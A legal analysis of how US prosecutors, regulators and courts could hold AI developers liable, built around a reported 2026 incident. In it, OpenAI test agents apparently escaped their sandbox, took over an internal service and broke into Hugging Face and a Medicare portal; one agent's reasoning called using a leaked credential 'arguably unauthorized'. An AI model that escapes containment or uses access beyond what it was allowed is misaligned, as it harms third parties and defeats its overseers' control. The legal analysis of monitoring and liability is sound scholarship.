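Prosecutors can try to prove what a company knew by adding up what its different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew it all. An appeals court upheld the conviction. Other courts have been wary of this idea, called collective knowledge.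 In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government use it to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

At OpenAI, one team knew in May that agents were getting online, and others knew in July that agents had taken over an internal service. Together they knew that the sandbox was unreliable and that the tests were continuing. That would help to prove recklessness, but none of them knew about a break-in at Hugging Face. The company's computers held records of what the agents were doing, but collective knowledge includes only what employees know, so a log that nobody has read does not count. Prosecutors also cannot establish intent by combining facts known to different employees if none of them had that intent.

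The other way is to prove willful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence do not meet this standard.

A manager who suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and turned off the network logs to avoid finding out would probably be willfully blind. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and drew the wrong conclusion, which is closer to negligence. A developer that has never built good monitoring is also unlikely to count as willfully blind unless it left the monitoring out to avoid bad news. The doctrine therefore discourages developers from shutting down monitoring they already have, but gives them little reason to build more.

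### Whether software can be an agent in law

Engineers call these systems "agents", but in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Employees are the usual example. If an AI system could be an agent in this sense, prosecutors might attribute its acts and state of mind to the developer, as they do with an employee's.

Prosecutors would then have as evidence one agent's written reasoning from the intrusion, which described using a leaked credential to attack Hugging Face and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human employee had written that sentence, it would be strong evidence of criminal intent.

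Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing around the end of September, as *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The comparison captures how serious the conduct was, but it supplies a human wrongdoer, and prosecutors don't have one.

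Current law treats software as a tool. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, says a computer program cannot be an agent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that AI does not have intent in the sense criminal law normally uses. A court could in principle extend the law of agency to AI, but a company could then be convicted whenever a model's reasoning led it to commit a crime, even if every employee had been careful. Courts usually leave such a large expansion of criminal law to Congress.

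Federal law already covers people who commit crimes through someone or something that cannot be guilty. A person who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had. A hacker therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the AI system that carried out the attack. But the word "willfully" again means that a human must have wanted the crime to happen.

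### Executives and the Park doctrine

In some industries, an executive can be guilty of a crime without taking part in the violation or knowing about it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national grocery chain. After inspectors repeatedly found rodents in an Acme warehouse, prosecutors charged Park, and a jury convicted him. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense.

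This responsible corporate officer doctrine would make it much easier to prosecute the head of an AI company, but prosecutors can use it only with a suitable statute. Park broke a food and drug law that makes it a crime to hold food in unsanitary conditions, whatever the defendant's state of mind. Some environmental laws also make responsible officers liable. No comparable statute covers AI models, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, intended the break-in or knowingly helped with it, just as they would for a junior engineer.

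Congress could change this by requiring developers to contain their models during tests and making it a misdemeanor to fail to do so. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that the model escaped and that the executive had the authority to prevent it. The law would give executives a strong reason to check the sandbox, but it could also punish people who had taken sensible precautions.

### Where liability would begin

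Small changes to the facts could make OpenAI guilty. Suppose an engineer had discovered on 12 July that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and had let the test continue because the results were interesting. A defense lawyer would say that the engineer merely failed to stop the break-in. Prosecutors would answer that OpenAI kept running the models on its own computers after an employee knew what they were doing. A jury could infer that the engineer had chosen to let the break-in continue. Because the engineer was doing the company's work, OpenAI could be liable too, and any later damage would have been caused at least recklessly.

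The real warnings were less specific. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network. They had good reason to fear that the agents might also misbehave outside it, but no evidence suggests that the staff wanted this or were sure it would happen.

A repeat incident would also strengthen the case. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its models could do this. Kajunju argued that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing".

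This argument will become stronger with time, but it does not fit most of the incidents made public so far. OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal on 19 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, although the company announced it afterwards. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered three organizations' systems only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. Neither company had ignored a public example. Knowing that something could happen is also different from intending it or being nearly certain that it will happen. Prosecutors would have a much better case if a developer reran a test in the same faulty sandbox after its models had escaped from it.

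Deliberate release is the clearest crime. An engineer who told a model to fetch the test's answers from Hugging Face's private database would be guilty of hacking, just as if the engineer had broken in without a model. The same is probably true of someone who puts a hacking model on the open internet to see what it can break into. That person need not choose the victims, since Morris was convicted even though he did not choose which computers his worm infected.

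### Crimes by users

A user who tells a model to break into a company's computers is guilty of hacking, just as if they had used any other program. *Amazon v. Perplexity* supports this view because the court treated the user as the person who gains access. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack, but did not change the elements of the crime.

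A developer is usually not criminally liable when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. Federal law punishes a person who aids a crime as if they had committed it, but in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said the helper must do something to further the crime and must intend to make it happen.

Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough to make a company guilty of aiding their crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over sales by dealers who supplied traffickers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in both cases. Although these were civil suits, the Court drew on criminal law to decide what counts as aiding. An AI developer with hundreds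 of millions of users, a few of whom commit fraud, is in a similar position.

A supplier runs a greater risk of criminal liability when it knows that a particular customer is breaking the law and helps anyway. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug company kept selling morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond what his patients could have needed. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with him. A developer would face a similar risk if it learned that a customer was running a ransomware operation and then removed the model's safeguards to keep the account. Advertising a model as a tool for breaking into bank accounts would also be good evidence of intent.

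Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to treat as aiding a crime. The developer usually does not know who has the model and cannot withdraw it. Unless it released the model to help criminals, general awareness of the danger would probably not be enough.

Sometimes nobody is criminally responsible for what an AI agent does. A user might ask an agent to collect statistics on medical spending, and the agent might break into a hospital's database to get them. If neither the user nor the developer intended a break-in, there may be nobody to convict, even though the same intrusion would be a felony for a human hacker.

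### The debate over using the Act

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Bailey is probably right about the present law but too pessimistic about changing it. Congress could make it a crime to recklessly allow any automated system to enter another person's computer without authorization. That would cover both a badly contained AI model and a conventional computer worm, so the law would remain technology-neutral. Such a law would make some security research riskier, and Congress would have to decide how much containment is enough.

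Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the intrusion in September and called the conduct of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Even if the conduct was reckless, prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

A civil case may answer the question sooner. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, and Hugging Face has two years to do so. It would have to prove the same violation as a prosecutor, but to a lower standard of proof, and the Act bars claims for negligent software design. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September under the state's anti-hacking law. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorization. Constantin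 (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the complaint also cites a California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

As of early December 2026, no federal criminal investigation of OpenAI over the intrusion was publicly known, although some state attorneys general were looking into it. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Prosecutors do not need a victim's permission to bring charges, and they do not have to prove malice for these offenses, but a weak case is less attractive to them when the victim is forgiving.

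The FBI declined to comment in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). This reveals little about whether there is an investigation, since a grand jury could be investigating in secret. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which in this case means until July 2031.

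## Charging decisions, compliance programs and settlements

Prosecutors do not have to charge a company, even when they can prove that it committed a crime. A company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits on its behalf, so the department could bring far more corporate cases than it does. It uses written policies to decide which cases to bring, and companies study these policies closely to learn how to avoid a charge.

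### The charging factors

The Justice Manual, the department's internal rulebook for its lawyers, has a chapter on companies titled *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*. It contains no presumption for or against charging a company. Prosecutors weigh eleven factors, including how serious the offense was, how many people took part, whether managers were involved and whether the company had done something similar before. They also consider whether the company reported the crime, cooperated and repaired the damage. They judge its compliance program, the internal system for preventing, detecting and correcting violations of law, both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges.

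The remaining factors are the interests of victims, the harm a charge would do to innocent employees, shareholders and the public, and whether prosecuting the individuals responsible or relying on civil or regulatory action would be enough.

Two of these factors could conflict in a case against an AI developer. A conviction might disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices that depend on the company's models, which is a reason for leniency. But prosecutors can more easily be lenient when a regulator can deal with the misconduct, and no federal regulator supervises AI models.

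The department also prefers charging individuals to charging companies. In December 2025 Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, reaffirmed a policy that makes prosecuting individual criminals, including executives, the "first priority", according to Mondaq's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. Under the same policy, some corporate misconduct does not justify prosecuting the company.

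### Credit for reporting and cooperating

On 10 March 2026, the department adopted a single Corporate Enforcement Policy. It applies to every part of the department except the Antitrust Division, according to Willkie's *DOJ's Newly Established National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces New Structure* (2026). Under the policy, a company will normally get a declination (a decision not to prosecute) if it voluntarily reports its crime, cooperates fully, fixes what went wrong, gives up its profits from the crime and compensates victims. It may not get one if there are aggravating circumstances, such as very serious harm or a recent similar offense.

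In July 2026, for example, the department declined to prosecute Campus Eye Management, which had reported suspected healthcare fraud and kickbacks. The company cooperated and agreed to compensate victims, while prosecutors charged one of its executives, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Sets Priorities for New National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026).

A report counts as voluntary only if the company makes it reasonably promptly, before the department knows about the crime or is about to find out. The report must also go to the department, so a developer that only described an incident on its website would not qualify.

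A company that cooperates and fixes the problem may still not qualify for a declination, perhaps because it reported too late. It will then generally get a non-prosecution agreement and a much smaller penalty, as Mintz's *One Fraud Division, Many Enforcement Questions* (2026) explains.

Cooperating means giving prosecutors the relevant facts, including those about the employees responsible, but a company does not have to waive attorney-client privilege. An AI developer would probably have to hand over its agents' logs and help investigators understand them. It might also offer to rerun the model under the same conditions. By offering credit for cooperation, prosecutors may therefore get evidence that a subpoena would not produce.

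### The October 2026 memo

The National Fraud Enforcement Division set out its own priorities on 1 October 2026. According to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, prosecutors considering fraud charges against a company "must place great weight" on factors including whether the case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses. They must still follow the department's general policies on companies.

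Most of the AI incidents of 2026 would fall outside this memo because they did not involve fraud. Even in fraud cases, the division concentrates on taxpayers' money and leaves corporate fraud in the private sector to the Criminal Division, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Justice Department Shuffles Enforcement to Fraud Division with New Regulations and Priorities*. But if a developer lied to the Pentagon about its model, the case would involve both a government program and national security. The division could also prosecute any other federal crime it uncovered during the investigation.

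The division also plans to create a whistleblower program, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). The program could push companies to report sooner, since a company might lose credit for voluntary reporting if an employee's tip reaches prosecutors first.

### The December 2026 memo on AI

Blanche sent the department's AI guidance to all component heads and US attorneys on 3 December 2026. The nine-page memo covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It supplements the department's general guidance on compliance programs, according to Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026).

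Blanche first restated the ordinary rules of liability. Using AI does not change the elements of a crime. An AI system's unexpected behavior does not by itself make a company guilty, but a company cannot escape liability by giving a task to AI.

Prosecutors may find a company's controls inadequate without proving criminal intent. The memo notes a few exceptions, including the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to maintain programs against money laundering. A bank that willfully fails to maintain one commits a crime even if nobody launders money through it, but AI developers face no comparable law.

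Prosecutors judge a compliance program by asking the Justice Manual's three questions: whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. For AI agents, they also look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risks of the work. A company that sends an agent to hunt for software flaws on the open internet would presumably need tighter controls than one whose agent sorts invoices. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not on their own show that a program is effective.

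The most demanding questions concern records. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI system did. For the people, this covers instructions, decisions, warnings and actions. Robinson explains that prosecutors may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

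Blanche singled out zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's choice of zero retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A law firm might have good reasons to choose it for confidential documents, but it would be harder to justify for an AI agent that can move money.

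The memo is less specific about testing. It requires no particular method, so prosecutors will have to decide case by case how much testing was enough. It cites the Accord, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, as a source of useful information. Smalley reports that the memo draws on the Accord when it calls for rigorous controls that keep the technology working as planned and let companies find and fix problems quickly. In the Department of Justice's news release, Weiss also urged companies to "scope agent authority", or limit what agents may do.

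When prosecutors consider charging a company, they will look at whether its leaders understood the risks of AI and set up suitable controls. Companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track risks and how managers learn about and respond to incidents.

A compliance program can earn credit even if it failed to prevent a crime, provided the company gave AI risks appropriate attention and resources. Early detection counts strongly in a company's favor if the company promptly fixes the problem and reports it to the authorities. Companies therefore have a reason to look for problems.

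The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular technology, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. This is consistent with the department's statement that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. A developer could ignore every recommendation without breaking the law, and prosecutors could consider its failure to follow them as a factor against it only if they were already considering a case. The SI Task Force may revise the memo as the technology changes.

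### Changes since 2024

In September 2024 the Department of Justice's Criminal Division added AI to the questions prosecutors ask companies, which are set out in its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). The new questions covered whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it used, whether its controls kept an AI system to its intended purpose, and how it trained staff. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) reported that prosecutors would also ask how far humans were involved.

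In the 2024 questions, the department treated AI mainly as a tool that companies use in their business. One of its worries was that employees would use AI to produce false approvals and documents. The 2026 memo expressly covers companies that develop AI, and it covers agents that act with little supervision in much more depth. The Attorney General issued it to the whole department, whereas the 2024 document belongs to the Criminal Division.

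The questions about records build on those the Criminal Division began asking companies in 2023 about employees' use of disappearing messages. Like zero data retention, such messages can deprive investigators of evidence. The 2024 guidance remains in force, so a developer under investigation may have to answer both sets of questions.

### Possible outcomes

If prosecutors have a case against a company, they usually negotiate with it. The main outcomes differ in what happens to the charge and how long the company remains bound by the terms.

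| Outcome | Criminal charge | Judge's role | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | None | No continuing supervision |
| Non-prosecution agreement | None if the company complies | None | Up to three years |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Filed, then dropped if the company complies | Approves the delay of the trial | About three years |
| Guilty plea | Conviction | Accepts the plea and sets the sentence | One to five years of probation for a felony |

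In a deferred prosecution agreement, the company normally admits to a written statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises to improve its compliance program. The department usually reserves the right to decide whether the company has broken the agreement, and in 2024 it decided that Boeing had. If it finds a breach, it can prosecute the company and use those admissions as evidence. Judges have little say over the terms. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a judge cannot reject such an agreement for being too lenient.

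A guilty plea is riskier for a company than a settlement that avoids conviction, because federal agencies can bar a convicted company from new contracts. Losing those contracts could cost a developer that sells to the Pentagon far more than the fine. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a felony is generally $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is higher. If a hacking incident cost its victim $2 million, for example, the maximum would be $4 million, which is very little for a company that earns billions.

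An effective compliance program can reduce a company's fine. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult but do not have to follow, a judge multiplies a base fine by a number that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points, which puts the fine between 1 and 2 times the base. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. The company loses that reduction if it learned of the crime and unreasonably delayed reporting it.

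Prosecutors can also require a company to pay an independent expert, called a monitor, to check its compliance and report to the department. Monitors often stay two or three years, and their reports are usually confidential. Under a May 2025 policy, Criminal Division prosecutors should consider whether a monitor's benefits justify the cost and whether another government body already oversees the company. The second consideration would favor a monitor for an AI developer, because no agency supervises its models. But monitors have become rare. The Criminal Division's Fraud Section imposed none in its 2025 settlements, although it indicted three companies that year after 15 years without indicting any, according to Sean Tonolli, a lawyer at the firm Cahill.

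### Terms that could bind an AI developer

Prosecutors can negotiate terms that no statute requires, so a settlement is probably the closest the department can come to regulating a developer. The company could agree to keep agents' logs, check its sandbox before each hacking test and let outside experts examine its models. It could also promise to report every new incident within a set number of days, a continuing duty that a subpoena cannot impose. If the crime arose from unsafe testing, the company might agree not to resume similar tests until a monitor approves the new controls.

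The Justice Department has already agreed to settle a civil case on terms that affect how a company builds software. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, agreed with the Antitrust Division to limit the data it uses to train its pricing models and to accept a monitor. In May 2026, the settlement was still under the court review that federal law requires, according to EDRM's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026).

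Such terms bind only the company that signs them, and they expire. A developer may replace its main models several times in three years, so a term about one model could soon be useless. Prosecutors would do better to write terms about how the company tests and monitors all its models. Appel reported that the department's Corporate Enforcement Section is to oversee compliance with criminal settlements. The section would probably need outside engineers to judge whether a sandbox was secure.

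A company will accept strong terms only if it believes prosecutors could win at trial. OpenAI, for instance, would have little reason to accept three years of supervision over the Hugging Face intrusion if its lawyers thought prosecutors could not prove intentional access.

### Two developers with the same incident

Suppose two developers each test an AI agent's hacking skills. Both agents escape their sandboxes and enter a hospital group's servers. At each company, an engineer notices and lets the agent carry on because the results are interesting. Prosecutors therefore have a plausible case against both companies.

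The first company has tested its sandbox and kept full logs. Its security team finds the intrusion the next morning, stops the test and warns the hospital group. Within a week, the company reports the engineer's conduct to the department and hands over the logs. Unless the harm was very serious, the department would probably decline to prosecute the company. The company would still have to compensate the hospital group, and prosecutors might charge the engineer.

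The second company has never tested its sandbox and deletes its logs after a few days. A manager learns about the intrusion but tells nobody outside the company. Four months later, the hospital group traces the attack and calls the FBI. The company can no longer report voluntarily, and because it never reported, it does not qualify for the lighter treatment given to companies whose reports fall short. Prosecutors could insist on a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea, and the company's poor controls would be a good argument for imposing a monitor.

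But the missing logs might also help the second company. Prosecutors would have to prove what the engineer knew, and without logs they would depend on testimony, internal messages and the hospital group's own records. If that evidence was weak, they might have no case to settle. Under the December memo, prosecutors can count poor records against a company when judging its compliance program, but poor records do not prove a crime.

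If nobody at either company had noticed the intrusion while it was happening, probably neither company would have committed a federal crime. Prosecutors would then treat the first company, which tested carefully, the same as the second, which was careless.

### Guidance as an unofficial safety standard

Companies often treat prosecutors' guidance as instructions even when it is not binding. The day after Blanche issued the memo, a trade publication for compliance officers ran the headline *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (Compliance Week, 2026). Lawyers will probably turn the memo's questions into checklists, and large customers may write them into contracts with AI suppliers.

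Courts can also give such guidance more force than prosecutors intended. The Sentencing Guidelines began to reward corporate compliance programs in 1991. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge relied partly on those rewards to conclude that directors must try to ensure that information about legal violations reaches them. Shareholders now regularly sue directors for failing in this duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so a shareholder could cite the December memo as evidence of what a careful board should have done.

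The administration does not want the memo to work as a rule. In February 2025, Bondi reinstated a ban on department guidance that effectively binds the public without going through the rulemaking process. Two months later, Blanche told prosecutors not to use criminal cases to impose regulations on the cryptocurrency industry. The disclaimers in the December memo follow the same approach, but companies may still adopt its recommendations out of caution.

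The memo may well become an informal standard for keeping records and supervising agents, especially at ordinary companies that use AI. It would be a poor standard for model safety because it sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and does not say which tests a model should pass before release. A developer could therefore keep perfect records and still lawfully release a dangerous model.

### Predictability and discretion

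Woodward said the guidance was meant to provide "predictability", and it does provide some. A company deciding whether to keep its agents' logs now knows that prosecutors may ask for them and may question a decision to delete them. Without the memo, the company might have learned this only during an investigation.

The memo mostly lists questions, however, and prosecutors decide what counts as a good answer. A developer cannot submit its compliance program for advance approval. If prosecutors later judge the program inadequate, the company generally cannot ask a court to overrule them, although it can still contest the charge. Two US attorneys could reach different conclusions about similar sandboxes. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a fixed list of controls would soon become outdated and suit a small company badly. But discretion also makes it easier for officials to favor companies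 with good political connections, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

The department did not have to ask for public comments because federal law exempts general statements of policy from that requirement. This let it act quickly, but comments could have exposed practical problems before the memo took effect. Hospitals and privacy groups, for example, could have pointed out that privacy law may lead a company to delete data that prosecutors would like it to keep. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat such choices.

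The effect on deterrence depends on how likely prosecution is. A developer that fears charges has good reason to invest in logs and monitoring, because they could make the difference between a declination and a conviction. A developer has much less to gain from them if its lawyers advise that a runaway agent is unlikely to lead to charges. The memo's incentives are therefore strongest for fraud and other crimes people commit deliberately with AI, and weakest for accidents in which nobody intended harm.

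## Fraud, false claims and broken promises about AI

Fraud is usually easier to prosecute than an accident involving a runaway AI agent, because a person tells the lie and their emails may show they knew the truth. Four federal laws matter most when someone lies about an AI system, and which one applies depends mainly on who was misled.

| Law | Typical victim | State of mind | Who brings the case | Main consequence |
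|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud statute | Anyone with money or property | Intent to defraud | The department | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Securities Exchange Act | Investors | Willfulness for a crime; recklessness can be enough in a civil case | The department or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Up to 20 years in prison, or civil penalties |
| False Claims Act | The federal government | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | The department or a whistleblower | Triple damages, plus a penalty for each claim |
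| FTC Act | Consumers | None required | The FTC, or the department on its behalf | An order to stop, with penalties only in some cases |

### Wire fraud and securities fraud

Wire fraud is the broadest of these offenses. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model instruction for juries, lists four elements. The defendant must have knowingly taken part in a scheme to get money or property through false statements or promises. The falsehoods must have been material, meaning they could influence someone to part with money or property. The defendant must have intended to deceive and cheat. The scheme must also have involved an interstate or foreign wire communication, and an email often qualifies.

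Prosecutors do not have to show that a fraud victim lost money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), an industrial painting company lied to Pennsylvania's transportation department about its bids on two projects, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No Loss, No Problem*. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims of such schemes paid because of a lie, even though they may have received their money's worth. The Supreme Court held that this is enough for fraud. A developer that wins a customer by lying about its model's safeguards could therefore be guilty even if the model works well.

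Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit securities fraud, including materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Shares in a private start-up are securities, so the law covers a pitch to a venture capital firm as well as a listed company's annual report. The SEC can sue over a violation, and the department can prosecute a willful one.

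### Founders who faked AI

The best-known defendant is Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He told investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases "without human intervention" and raised more than $40 million, according to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. If they can prove this, it will be good evidence of intent, since a founder who believed the claims would have had little reason to hide the numbers.

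Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars, according to The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025). A grand jury indicted Saniger in April 2025 for securities fraud and wire fraud, and he pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), published in June, called the prosecution the first case about AI claims to investors that was heading for trial instead of a settlement. The court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026.

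Other founders have pleaded guilty. Shaukat Shamim told investors that YouPlus had AI software that analyzed online videos, but employees in India watched the videos and made slides. Shamim obtained about $6.4 million through false claims about revenue and customers and was sentenced to 30 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 2.5 Years In Prison*. Mina Tadrus took more than $5.7 million from at least 31 people for a hedge fund that he falsely said traded with AI. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to repay $4.2 million, according to the department's *Founder of Purported Artificial Intelligence-Powered Hedge Fund Sentenced to 30 Months*.

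Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising company Kubient, had employees invent reports from an AI tool meant to detect fraud. Kubient raised more than $32 million in two share offerings. Roberts received a year and a day in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*.

Some "AI fraud" cases have little to do with AI. In April 2026, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI tools for training staff. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the $421 million in revenue the company reported for 2023 was fake. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the alleged scheme is conventional accounting fraud, although the department presented the case as one about the AI boom.

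None of these companies trained advanced general-purpose models, and their alleged lies were simple. A jury can easily understand an allegation that a company passed off people's work as software's. A large developer plainly has a model, so a fraud case against it would more likely concern its claims about test results, security or the use of customers' data. Those claims are harder to prove false. For example, if a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the figure may depend on which requests its staff tried.

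### The False Claims Act

A developer that sells to federal agencies is also subject to the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, such as an invoice, or makes a false statement material to such a claim. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough, so the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to cheat.

A false statement about a minor contract term will not usually make a company liable. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that materiality depends on the statement's effect on "the likely or actual behavior of the recipient" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement*, 2025). If an agency learns that a safeguard is missing and keeps paying in full, the company can argue that the safeguard was not material.

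A company that loses pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. The 2025 inflation adjustment set that penalty at $14,308 to $28,619.

Private citizens can sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret while the department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A successful whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not. An engineer who knows that a promised safeguard does not exist therefore has a strong financial reason to come forward. But these suits face a constitutional challenge. A federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, although several appeals courts had earlier upheld them.

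The department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, had to score its own security on a scale from −203 to 110, and in 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

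The government does not need to show that anyone exploited a security flaw. Later in 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over alleged security flaws in gene-sequencing machines it sold to federal agencies. The department argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. Illumina denied the allegations.

An AI developer could be liable on the same basis. Its contract might require a human to approve before an AI agent deletes any file. If the developer billed the agency knowing that the approval step did not work, its invoices could be false even if no agent had deleted anything.

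### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends an agency 24 monthly invoices of $500,000 each, for a total of $12 million. It certifies that it keeps complete logs of what its AI agents do, although its managers know that the logging often fails. A court finds that the service without reliable logs was worth only $400,000 a month.

The government's damages are 24 × $100,000, or $2.4 million, which triples to $7.2 million. The penalties for 24 false invoices add between $343,392 and $686,856, so the developer owes roughly $7.5 million to $7.9 million. If the court found the service worthless without the logs, the damages would be the full $12 million before tripling, and the developer would owe more than $36 million.

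The developer could have reduced the damages by reporting the violation early. A court can award double damages instead of triple if a company tells the department what it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

The False Claims Act is a weaker threat when an agency pays very little. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to their chatbots for $1. Triple damages on a $1 contract come to $3, so almost all the liability would come from the penalties.

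### How the FTC and the department divide consumer protection

Most chatbot users are neither investors nor federal officials. The FTC is their main federal protector because the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

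An unfairness claim does not require a lie, so it could cover a developer with poor safeguards. The closest precedent is a case against the hotel group Wyndham, brought after hackers broke into its network three times and stole guests' card details. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to argue that the company's weak security was itself unfair. But courts may reject a vague remedy. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to make its security reasonable without saying how.

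The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. In 2020, for example, it accused Zoom of falsely telling users that their video calls had end-to-end encryption. Zoom settled by agreeing to improve its security and paid no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties if a company breaks an existing FTC order, an FTC rule or certain statutes, such as the children's online privacy law. It can also seek them if the company knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a case against someone else. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

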